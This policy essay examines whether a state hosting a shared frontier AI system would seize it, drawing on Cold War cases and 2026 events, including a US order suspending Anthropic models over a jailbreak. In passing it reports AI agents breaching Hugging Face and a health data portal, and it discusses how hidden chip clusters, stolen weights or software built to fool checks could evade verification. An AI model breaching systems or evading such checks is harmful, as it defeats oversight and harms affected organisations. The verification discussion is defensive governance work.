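When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, its strategic nuclear weapons were in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Ukraine had 176 intercontinental missiles and a fleet of bombers, with about 1,900 warheads for them, more than Britain, France and China had combined.

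The four countries agreed at Minsk on 30 December to put these weapons under a joint command of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a loose association of former Soviet republics. The Russian president would decide whether to use them, with the agreement of the other three leaders. This gave Ukraine a formal veto, but the codes and launch equipment stayed in Moscow, and a leader who withheld consent had no reliable way to block a launch.

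In April 1992 Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, claimed administrative control over the strategic forces on Ukrainian soil. Ukraine would pay, house and supply the troops and ask them to swear loyalty to it, while the joint command kept the authority to launch. Moscow objected because controlling the troops might eventually give Ukraine control of the missiles. In July 1993 the Ukrainian parliament declared the weapons themselves Ukrainian property.

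Ukraine still could not fire the weapons. Its engineers had a better chance than most of defeating the locks, since a Ukrainian factory had built many of the largest Soviet missiles. Outside estimates of the time needed ranged from several months to more than a year. Ukraine also had no industry for making or servicing warheads. Soviet engineers had designed the missiles to reach the United States, which made them poorly suited to targets as close as Moscow. Many officers at the bases had ties to Russia, so an attempt to defeat the locks would have been hard to hide. Ukraine would therefore have faced Russian threats and Western isolation before it had a working deterrent.

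The joint command lasted about eighteen months. Russia had set up its own defence ministry in 1992 and wanted the weapons for itself. In June 1993 the member states abolished the command, and its head, Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, handed his launch equipment to the Russian military. Because Russia had held the codes from the start, it gained sole authority over the shared arsenal without sending troops. Partners who could vote on how a shared AI system was used, but had no technical control over it, would be in Ukraine's position.

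Ukraine could bargain because nobody could safely remove the warheads without its help. In January 1994 Kravchuk, Boris Yeltsin and Bill Clinton signed a statement under which Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads to Russia within ten months, and Russia would deliver fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium for Ukraine's power stations in the same period. The United States would pay Russia $60 million in advance towards the fuel and give Ukraine aid for dismantling the missiles. Each side could compare what it had sent with what it had received, and stop if the other fell behind. The American and Soviet delegations of 1946 never offered each other an exchange like this.

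Ukraine also wanted protection. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it. The last warheads had left Ukraine by June 1996. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded on a much larger scale in 2022.

Ukraine received the first fuel while it still had warheads to withhold. But the promise to respect its borders had to hold after the warheads were gone, when Ukraine had much less leverage over a stronger neighbour. Fearon argues that a rising state cannot credibly make this kind of promise. A partner that gave up its copy of an AI model, or its share of the key, would be wise to prefer compensation it could collect during the exchange.

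### Intelsat: a leader that gave up votes

The United States could have built a satellite network alone, since it had a large technical lead and all the Western world's launch rockets. Yet in 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with three presidential appointees on its board of fifteen, to set up a global system with other countries. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* traces this decision to the Cold War. President Kennedy wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. Without COMSAT, officials expected AT&T, the American telephone company, to build a monopoly serving mainly rich countries.

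The interim agreements of 1964 put COMSAT in charge of running the system. Each country's share of the votes depended on its use of international telephone lines, which gave the United States about 60%. New members could dilute that share, but never below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without American consent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% on top of the American votes, and some of that had to come from Europe. For a few of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5% between them, so the Europeans alone could delay such a decision but not block it. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

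The United States would have gained little by seizing the satellites, because an international call needs a ground station at each end. The other members owned the stations in their countries and could have switched them off. A seizure would therefore have destroyed most of the system's value, and in Powell's model no shift in power could justify a loss that large. Washington also needed other countries' votes in the international body that allocated radio frequencies, and it wanted the goodwill that came from sharing the system. The armed forces had their own classified satellites, so the United States had little military reason to seize the shared ones.

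Negotiation then reduced American dominance. The Europeans had accepted the interim terms because the agreement required new talks by 1969, when they expected to be stronger. Those talks produced permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973. The agreements capped the American vote at 40%, regardless of how much the United States used the system, and COMSAT lost its role as manager after a transition that ended in 1979.

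A dominant state thus kept its promise to give up power, though the commitment problem might suggest that it would not. It already had what it most wanted from the early years: a say over which type of satellite to build, and global coverage in time for the moon landing. Its technical lead was also expected to shrink, so waiting or refusing would not have improved its position. In an Intelsat for AGI, the strongest member might instead grow stronger before the talks on permanent terms.

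The United States could also press its partners by restricting access to its rockets, which, unlike Intelsat, were not shared. In the 1970s it would launch the Franco-German Symphonie satellites only if their owners did not use them for commercial service in competition with Intelsat. This protected Intelsat from a rival, but Europe responded by developing its own rocket, Ariane.

Intelsat eventually lost its importance as domestic and regional satellites took some of its business and fibre-optic cables took most of the telephone calls. Its members privatised it in 2001.

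### What separated Suez from the others

| System | Who held it | What a seizure would have gained | Could others see and answer it? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suez Canal | Egypt held the canal; the company held foreign assets | Tolls and prestige, twelve years early | They saw it at once, but neither pressure nor invasion reversed it | Egypt kept the canal, promised passage and paid compensation |
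| NATO nuclear weapons | Allied troops guarded many sites; Americans held the codes | A locked bomb that might work after long effort | Americans on site would notice, and Washington could use force or end military support | No known seizure |
| Soviet weapons in Ukraine | Ukraine held the missiles; Moscow held the codes | For Ukraine, bargaining power and perhaps a working arsenal later | Work on the locks would be hard to hide and would bring threats and isolation | Russia took sole launch authority; Ukraine traded the weapons for fuel, aid and promises |
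| Intelsat | An American company ran the satellites; members owned ground stations | Satellites with few partners to call | Members would know at once and could switch off their stations | Members negotiated the American share down, then privatised the system |

Egypt could operate the canal without its former partners, and any response from them would hurt them too. The United States was in the same position with Britain in 1946. Turkey and Ukraine held nuclear weapons but lacked the codes, and the United States needed foreign ground stations to carry foreign calls over Intelsat's satellites. This suggests that a state is more likely to take a shared system when it can run everything it needs by itself. Whether others could see the seizure mattered less than might be expected, since everyone saw Egypt take the canal and nobody could undo it.

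A host with a usable copy of an AI model, enough chips and a loyal staff would resemble Egypt. If it held only encrypted weights and the keys were kept abroad, it would be closer to Ukraine. A host's position can change. Egypt's former partners lost their leverage when their troops left and Egypt found other pilots. A host that trained its own engineers could become independent of its partners just as quietly.

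Four cases are too few to estimate how often shared systems fail. Even in a random sample, one seizure by a host in four cases would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 81% (95% confidence interval). This sample is not random, because historians remember Suez for ending in an invasion, while shared systems that worked without trouble attract little attention. Secrecy may also hide failures, since much of the record on nuclear weapons in Turkey remains classified. All four cases date from the Cold War or its immediate aftermath, when fear of a wider war restrained several of the governments involved.

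Two kinds of case would count against the pattern. In the first, a state seizes a system it cannot run profitably alone. Iran did this in 1951, when it nationalised the British-owned oil industry although foreign companies controlled the tankers and the markets. A boycott cut Iran's oil exports to almost nothing, and Britain and the United States helped overthrow the prime minister two years later. Iranian leaders either misjudged the response or valued control of the oil more than the income.

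In the other case, a state could run a shared system alone but leaves it shared. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands have jointly owned the uranium-enrichment company Urenco since the 1970s, with a plant in each country. Any of the three could occupy the plant on its soil, and none has. They are allies, and each already gets the fuel it wants, so none has much to gain from a seizure. It would be stronger evidence if a host left a system shared when it could expect a large and lasting advantage over its partners from seizing it.

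## How governments share and withhold AI today

The United States can control the AI models that American companies rent to the rest of the world, much as Egypt could control the Suez Canal, because the developers and most of their computers are within reach of American law. In June 2026 it used that power on a frontier model for the first time, to withhold the model rather than take it over.

### The order of 12 June

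Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing software flaws before attackers exploit them.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, about two of its newer models. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter as requiring a licence before Anthropic let any "foreign person" anywhere in the world use either model. Anthropic risked civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. The order also covered foreigners in the United States, except permanent residents, and Anthropic's own foreign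 employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone and kept only its older models running.

The letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had got Fable to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

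The government and Anthropic disagreed about how much the jailbreak mattered. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's case as presented by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that the jailbreak could make Fable usable as a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. It later reported that every model it tested, including several much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake.

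Some reporters heard that officials' real concern was China. Punto Informatico's *Leader politici vogliono usare i modelli di Anthropic* relays a Wired report that officials objected to Anthropic giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company they believed had Chinese ties. A spokesperson called the claim false. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control office, told Congress in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. That explanation is broad enough to be consistent with either account.

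Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026), and the company restored the model to a set of American organisations. Lutnick withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

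### An uncertain law that worked anyway

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether the department's authority extended that far. One of the rules that Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order applied equally to a Canadian hospital. Another rule allows interim controls on emerging technology, but only if there is an export.

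It is unclear what Anthropic was exporting, because a foreign customer gets the model's answers but not its weights. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. It could argue that the answers reveal the technology, because a rival can train its own model to imitate large numbers of them, a method called distillation. But under the same rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program does not count as an export, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

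Anthropic obeyed the order at once. One company challenged it in court on 23 June, but the government withdrew the order a week later, far sooner than such cases usually end. Bostrom's plan for an AGI company depends on property rights that courts already enforce, and this episode suggests that a host government can get its way before a court has time to consider whether the government acted lawfully.

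The dispute also gave the government more influence over Anthropic. The company promised American agencies earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help test them and computing power for government research. An executive order of 2 June had already asked developers to share frontier models with the government up to 30 days before release. Sharing was voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his office had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate. Spencer Fane, an American law firm, points out that the letter ending the controls contains no criteria for reimposing them and no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic's promises, made under pressure, come close to the mandatory reporting and testing that the Cairo Review predicted as the first stage of government control.

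### What other governments did

A European Commission spokesman called AI-enabled hacking a shared challenge and objected to measures that discriminated against partners, according to *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Britain lobbied for an exemption, but an anonymous source cited in City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* put the chances of getting one at zero. President Macron of France, who was hosting the G7 summit that week, pleaded with the United States not to keep the best AI to itself. He also warned that American AI companies could lose value if Washington switched off access like a light, according to Newsday (2026).

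The G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models. Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* reports that the partners could be countries or companies, and that the talks were mainly with Lutnick. The EU also held talks with the White House. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) observes that the EU had to negotiate for access to a company's product with the US government, which could switch the product off.

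None of these accounts describes a threat by the Netherlands or Japan to withhold chip-making equipment. The stakes were probably too low. Foreign users had used Fable for only three days, they could still use older models, and Sacks had said publicly that the administration wanted the controls lifted as soon as possible. A permanent cut-off of a model that hospitals and armies had used for years might provoke a much stronger response.

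The order strengthened the case for independence. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes politicians in several European countries demanding AI that no foreign government could turn off. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain, much as Abecassis and colleagues propose. The European Commission had already published a plan on 3 June to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. That is growth of 17–25% a year, whereas Abecassis and colleagues expect the cost of a leading training run to grow about thirteenfold between 2025 and 2028. Europe could become less dependent at that pace but would be unlikely to catch up.

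Allies can also lose access without any order. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch in June. In September Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1 to test before release, but did give similar American organisations access, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing the older Mythos 5 that month, after months of talks, but did not have the newer version.

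### Was this a seizure?

The order showed that a host state can cut off every foreign user of a frontier model in one evening by sending a letter. Close allies received no warning and no exemption. A country that depends on a foreign AI company therefore also depends on that company's government, regardless of what the contract promises.

The order is much weaker evidence that the United States wants sole control of advanced AI. A government racing for a decisive advantage would probably keep the model running for itself, but this order took Fable away from Americans too. The controls also ended soon after Anthropic changed its safeguards, which fits a security concern better than a plan for dominance. However, American organisations got Mythos back first, so the government was willing to put its own country ahead of its allies once it had to choose.

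The episode may have been short mainly because Americans lost access. Rozenshtein thinks the government wanted a quick end because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. The pressure to end a ban quickly could weaken if companies become able to check users' nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's advice to businesses, suggests that they consider ways of doing so. The next order could then exclude foreigners without affecting Americans, which would make it much easier for the host country to keep in force.

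### A dispute over control at home

The US government had already been in a dispute with Anthropic over who decides how the company's models are used. The Defense Department wanted contracts that let it use AI "for any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to fill its orders. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused the terms, President Trump instead told all federal agencies to stop using its models. In March, the department declared the company a "supply chain risk", which also barred defence contractors from using its models in government work (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked the designation, but the two sides were still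 in court in June.

Some people in the industry saw the June order as further punishment. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. Personal hostility, rather than competition with foreign countries, could therefore explain part of what happened.

In February, the US government had a legal tool to force Anthropic to serve it, but ended the partnership instead. It could do so because other American companies sold comparable models. Competition between developers gives governments less reason to seize any one model, but that protection would disappear if one company's models became far better than the rest. The dispute also showed that two partners can agree on who owns a system and who may use it, yet still have a serious falling-out over its purpose. An international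 project would need nine or more governments to agree on questions about weapons and surveillance.

### Nexperia: half a supply chain

The Dutch government went further in 2025 with Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in enormous numbers. It cuts circuits into silicon wafers mainly in Germany and Britain, and about 70% of the chips from its European factories then went to China for packaging.

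On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no government had used before. He gave himself the power to block or reverse decisions at the chipmaker Nexperia, without taking ownership of it, because he feared that its Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. A court in Amsterdam suspended the chief executive and put the Nexperia shares held by its parent company, Wingtech, under a custodian's control.

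China responded within days by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories. Carmakers around the world warned of shortages, and Honda cut production in North America. Nexperia's Dutch managers then stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plant. The Chinese managers told their staff to ignore instructions from the Netherlands and looked for wafer suppliers in China. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of October, China began to allow exports for civilian use. The Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November, but the court's measures stayed in force and the dispute between the Dutch and Chinese sides of the company continued.

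By Powell's condition, no shift in power can justify a seizure that destroys half or more of what is at stake. If Nexperia had permanently lost the 70% of its European output that passed through China, the Dutch intervention would have been well above that threshold. But the minister was trying to prevent a loss and probably did not expect such a severe response. The protection also weakened over time, because each half of Nexperia began looking for a replacement for the other. Once both had found one, neither would have much left to withhold.

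Withholding supplies would work more slowly against a host that had seized an AI system than against a car factory, which stops within weeks if it is missing a chip. A data centre can run for years on the chips it already has.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China share no AI system, but in 2026 they began to set up ways to manage the technology's dangers. At a summit in Washington in late September, Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on AI. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The two governments have given partly different accounts.

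| Subject | What both governments have said | What only one has said |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | They will set one up | The United States says it will be a direct line for alerting each other to serious incidents |
| Dialogue | It will cover risks and benefits, and the next exchange would take place in November | The United States says the leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" |
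| Testing of models | Nothing specific | The United States expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release |
| Human control | In 2024, that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | In 2026, the United States expected to discuss keeping human judgement in command of AI |
| Shenzhen meeting | The two leaders want stable relations | China says they pledged greater cooperation on AI |

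Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, made the American statements about testing and human judgement in a speech on 10 November. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* based its report of the Shenzhen pledge on the Chinese account of the meeting, before the United States had published its own.

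The only clear understanding about military decisions dates from November 2024, when Xi and Joe Biden, then the American president, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement, but it covers only nuclear weapons, and neither side can inspect the other's command systems to verify that humans remain in control. Bessent's phrase about human judgement is broader, but it describes what the United States hoped to discuss, not a promise by either country.

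### What an incident channel could do

Both governments want a channel because of recent accidents. In July, AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how Washington or Beijing could convince the other that a similar break-in was not a deliberate attack.

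A channel for governments to report AI incidents to each other might reduce suspicion when a report arrives but increase it when none does. Suppose an agent on American computers gets into a Chinese hospital's network, and Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that the US government did it on purpose. Suppose Beijing also believes that Washington would promptly report 80% of accidents but only 10% of deliberate attacks. A prompt report would then lower Beijing's estimate to about 5%, and the lack of one would raise it to about 66%.

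Silence would be dangerous because it might only mean that an American company had not told its own government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, argues in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first have to require their big AI companies to report serious incidents at home, and then agree on when to notify each other. A report would also mean little if an attacker could send one just as easily. In the example, if Washington would report 80% of attacks too, Beijing's suspicion would stay at 30% whether or not it received a report. The two governments might therefore have to share evidence that is hard to fake but awkward to hand over, such as an agent's activity logs.

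The two governments do not appear to have agreed on what counts as an incident. One investor quoted in the Straits Times asks whether the theft of a model would count. Theft would be among the most important incidents to report for a shared AI system, because copying the weights is one way to seize it. But a government that had stolen a model would be very unlikely to report the theft.

### Rivalry and its limits

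Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States issued new rules on remote access to advanced AI chips. Export controls on the hardware do not stop a Chinese company from renting time on such chips in another country's data centre, so a company that cannot import them may still be able to use them. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to close that gap. Washington was trying to withhold computing from China in much the same legal way as it had withheld Fable from everyone, by treating remote use as something it could control.

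China threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the matter. It could restrict exports of rare earths or metals such as gallium and germanium, which electronics manufacturers need. A wider trade truce was due to run until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Yet the meeting went ahead, and China announced more cooperation on AI. Bessent, who is leading the new dialogue, runs one of the departments that helped draft the latest restrictions. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that his speech described competition and shared responsibility as parts of the same relationship. So far, rivalry seems to have limited cooperation without ending it. The two governments will discuss accidents that could hurt them both while competing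 over the chips and models that could put one ahead.

After the September summit, Trump claimed that the United States led China in AI by at least a year. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Friedman expected this objection to Plan A, which would give up the American lead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, thinks Trump's confidence makes him more willing to hold talks, but considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suspects that September's modest results were already close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

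These talks have survived, but that is not strong evidence that deeper cooperation would. Neither country has had to slow a project, admit an inspector or give up any chips, so neither gains much by walking out. The arrangement also depends heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem as long as they were both in charge, but Trump has two years left in office.

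Earlier communication channels between the United States and China have failed when relations were worst. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control over US arms sales to Taiwan. If China also suspended the AI dialogue in response to the new chip rules, that would be much stronger evidence that rivalry was ending cooperation, not just limiting it.

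## How large the advantage would be and whether a grab would be seen

Partners in a shared frontier system would have to give up far more than Washington and Beijing have given up for their AI talks, and each would wonder whether it could do better alone. That depends largely on how much lasting power a state could gain by seizing the system and how soon the others would notice.

### How a small lead could grow

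A state with the best AI could use it to break into a rival's networks, or use it across the economy and spend the extra income on chips and weapons. It could also use the AI for AI research, so that each model helped build the next one sooner. Research matters most to the argument for a decisive advantage because it could make a small lead grow.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be enough to dominate a rival. They picture AI progress as a series of capability levels, where the leader might need to be at level 30, for example, while its rival was still at level 15.

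Suppose each level takes six months of ordinary research. In the earlier example, where AI made research ten times faster, a six-month head start became five years of progress, or ten levels. If AI made research fifteen times faster, the lead would be 15 levels, provided nobody stole the leader's work in the meantime.

AI would have to take over nearly all of the research to speed it up that much. If AI did half the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only twice as fast. To make research fifteen times faster, AI would have to do 93% of the work instantly. Experiments also need chips, and adding AI researchers does not give a laboratory more of them.

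Researchers disagree about whether AI will speed up its own development this much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite evidence that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. But AI might find more efficient ways to train its successors, and those gains might not shrink in the same way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call it an open question whether anyone could build a large lead.

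People in the industry take the possibility seriously. Fudenberg and Koh cite a July 2026 statement in which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. The statement is good evidence of what these employees fear, but it does not measure how much faster research has become. Counting AI-written code would not measure it either, because a laboratory can produce code faster without making discoveries faster.

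### How far ahead the leaders are

Wildeford and Delaney put the American lead over China at about six months. The LessWrong critique of Plan A puts it at perhaps eight, and Trump claimed in September 2026 that it was at least a year. Trump had a political reason to choose a large number, but even careful estimates are uncertain because companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. If American companies kept models in-house for four months and Chinese companies for one, a six-month gap between released models would mean a nine-month gap between each side's best models.

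The gap in computing power is easier to measure because analysts can count chips. By the count Abecassis and colleagues used, the United States had 4.7 times as much computing power as China in October 2025. With a stolen model, China would have an equally good AI but could run only about a fifth as many copies as the United States could.

Theft is a realistic way to catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five levels of cybersecurity, the highest of which could withstand a top-priority operation by a leading state. Analysts generally place AI companies at level two or three, and the companies could not reach level four or five within a few months. Distillation is easier than theft because it requires only ordinary customer access.

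In the earlier example of a state deciding whether to seize a shared system, a 4% chance per period of losing its lead for good was enough to make cooperation the better choice. If rivals usually catch up within a year, the real chance is many times higher. The argument for seizure therefore holds only if the leader uses its lead to do something irreversible before rivals catch up.

### What a few months would buy

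A short lead would probably leave the balance of economic power much as it was. Suppose AI raises the leader's growth to 30% a year while its rival, without the same AI, grows by 3%. After six months, the leader's economy would have grown by 12% relative to its rival's. If AI instead doubled the leader's economy every year, the relative gain would be 39%. Once the rival had the same AI and grew as fast, the leader would keep its relative gain but stop adding to it.

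Military power might take even longer to change. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ding and Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and doubt that states can quickly turn AI into military dominance. A state needs large numbers of drones and other weapons as well as good software, and better designs would not help much until factories had built the weapons. Progress in robotics has also been comparatively slow.

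The leader would also have to overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon gives practical reasons for expecting nuclear deterrence to survive AGI. Nobody can rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions, and the defender can add decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. If a rival has 100 launchers and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, there is still a 63% chance that at least one survives. A flaw shared by all the launchers would make the attack easier, but the attacker could not be sure the flaw was still there.

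A lead of a few months would probably matter most in cyber operations, because they need no new factories. A state with better AI might find flaws in its rival's networks that the rival could not find. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that nobody yet knows whether AI will help attackers more than defenders. A successful attack on the rival's data centres could also lengthen the lead, which is one reason even a short lead might frighten the state that is behind.

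Very fast progress would lengthen the lead but, as Katzke and Futerman pointed out, leave little time to work out how to control the AI. A lead of months therefore looks valuable but not obviously decisive, unless AI research speeds up enormously and the developers keep control of the AI.

### What outsiders can see

Chips are easiest to track when they are new. According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), Taiwan's TSMC alone makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that only three firms make the fast memory these chips need, and only one makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a handful of factories could therefore record almost every new chip and follow it to a data centre.

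Chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, a research group that counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but the large data centres it had located held only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues would start with several years of sales records from chipmakers and server manufacturers. They think even a classified government project will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point.

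A large data centre is also hard to disguise because it gives off a lot of heat. A site with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Buildings that small rarely have large cooling towers, so its towers stand out in satellite images. Smaller sites use ordinary cooling equipment.

The last two columns of the table show how long each site would take to reach two proposed limits on training. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and members of Forethought's project would need approval for runs above 10²⁷. The times assume that an H100 achieves 40% of its peak 10¹⁵ operations a second in training.

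| Size in H100s | Power | What might give the site away | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant and power lines | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers too big for the building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 1 month | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost nothing, since it fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 790 years |

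A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could break the stricter limit in three days but would need eight years to break the looser one. The looser limit is therefore much easier to enforce, though it also allows much more powerful models. Both limits would have to fall as algorithms improved.

The 10-megawatt figure comes from one study, in which a computer program examined satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that a single study cannot establish the smallest detectable site, and intelligence agencies may do better. However, nobody was trying to hide the data centres in the study. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state could hide a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, although the larger one would be difficult to hide.

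*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly concludes that a state that already had the chips could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000. About 500 data centres worldwide have enough power for a cluster of that size. Chips become about 1.6 times more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site would hold more than ten times as much computing power after five years, while looking the same from overhead.

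Secret data centers in ordinary buildings may be a bigger worry than ones in exotic locations. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could put the equivalent of 100,000 H100s under the sea, but only with a large marine operation that satellites could probably track during construction. An underground site would be easier to maintain, and an ordinary industrial building would be even easier to set up, because chips could arrive in normal deliveries and staff could come and go without attracting attention.

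None of these methods can detect a copied model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. The slow outgoing connections in Plan A's whitesites would make theft harder, but no satellite could find the file once it had left the building. Inspectors might notice the chips that ran it, but a thief could run a few copies on a handful of chips and would need a large site only to use the model on a national scale or to train a successor.

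Outsiders also cannot see a model that a developer keeps to itself. They can judge a data centre's size much better than what it is being used for.

### How far verification research has got

Researchers want to close that gap with tools inside the data centre. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check what large numbers of chips are doing:

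- Security features built into the chips could record what they run.
- Devices on the network cables could copy the data passing between chips, for comparison with what the operator declared.
- Power meters and similar sensors could show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing. Inspectors could then rerun samples of it on chips they trust.
- Whistleblower programmes could encourage staff to report violations.
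- Inspectors could interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
- National intelligence agencies could use spies and intercepted communications.

States could start on the last three with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government whose staff were loyal or frightened. The three technical methods could eventually provide stronger evidence. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round them until engineers make substantial progress on a long list of problems, including building tamper-proof enclosures and detecting software written to fool the checks. They do not say how long this will take.

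*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford University's Martin School, proposes special checking hardware in each country's data centres and one data centre that both sides have verified and trust, which could analyse the records without showing either side the other's secrets. According to the report, states could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres "within a few years if serious efforts are made". Even if that is right, the tools would arrive after several more generations of frontier models.

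Early trials of verification methods have begun. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, which the engineering company Amodo published after the July 2026 statement, describes the company's test of network taps and repeated computation on one rack of chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing methods on racks in a research cluster while a government-funded team tries to defeat them, and will publish the failures as well as the successes. Amodo sells its engineering skills, so it has an interest in sounding hopeful. Success on one rack also wouldn't show that the method works across a site with tens of thousands of chips, controlled by a government that wants to cheat.

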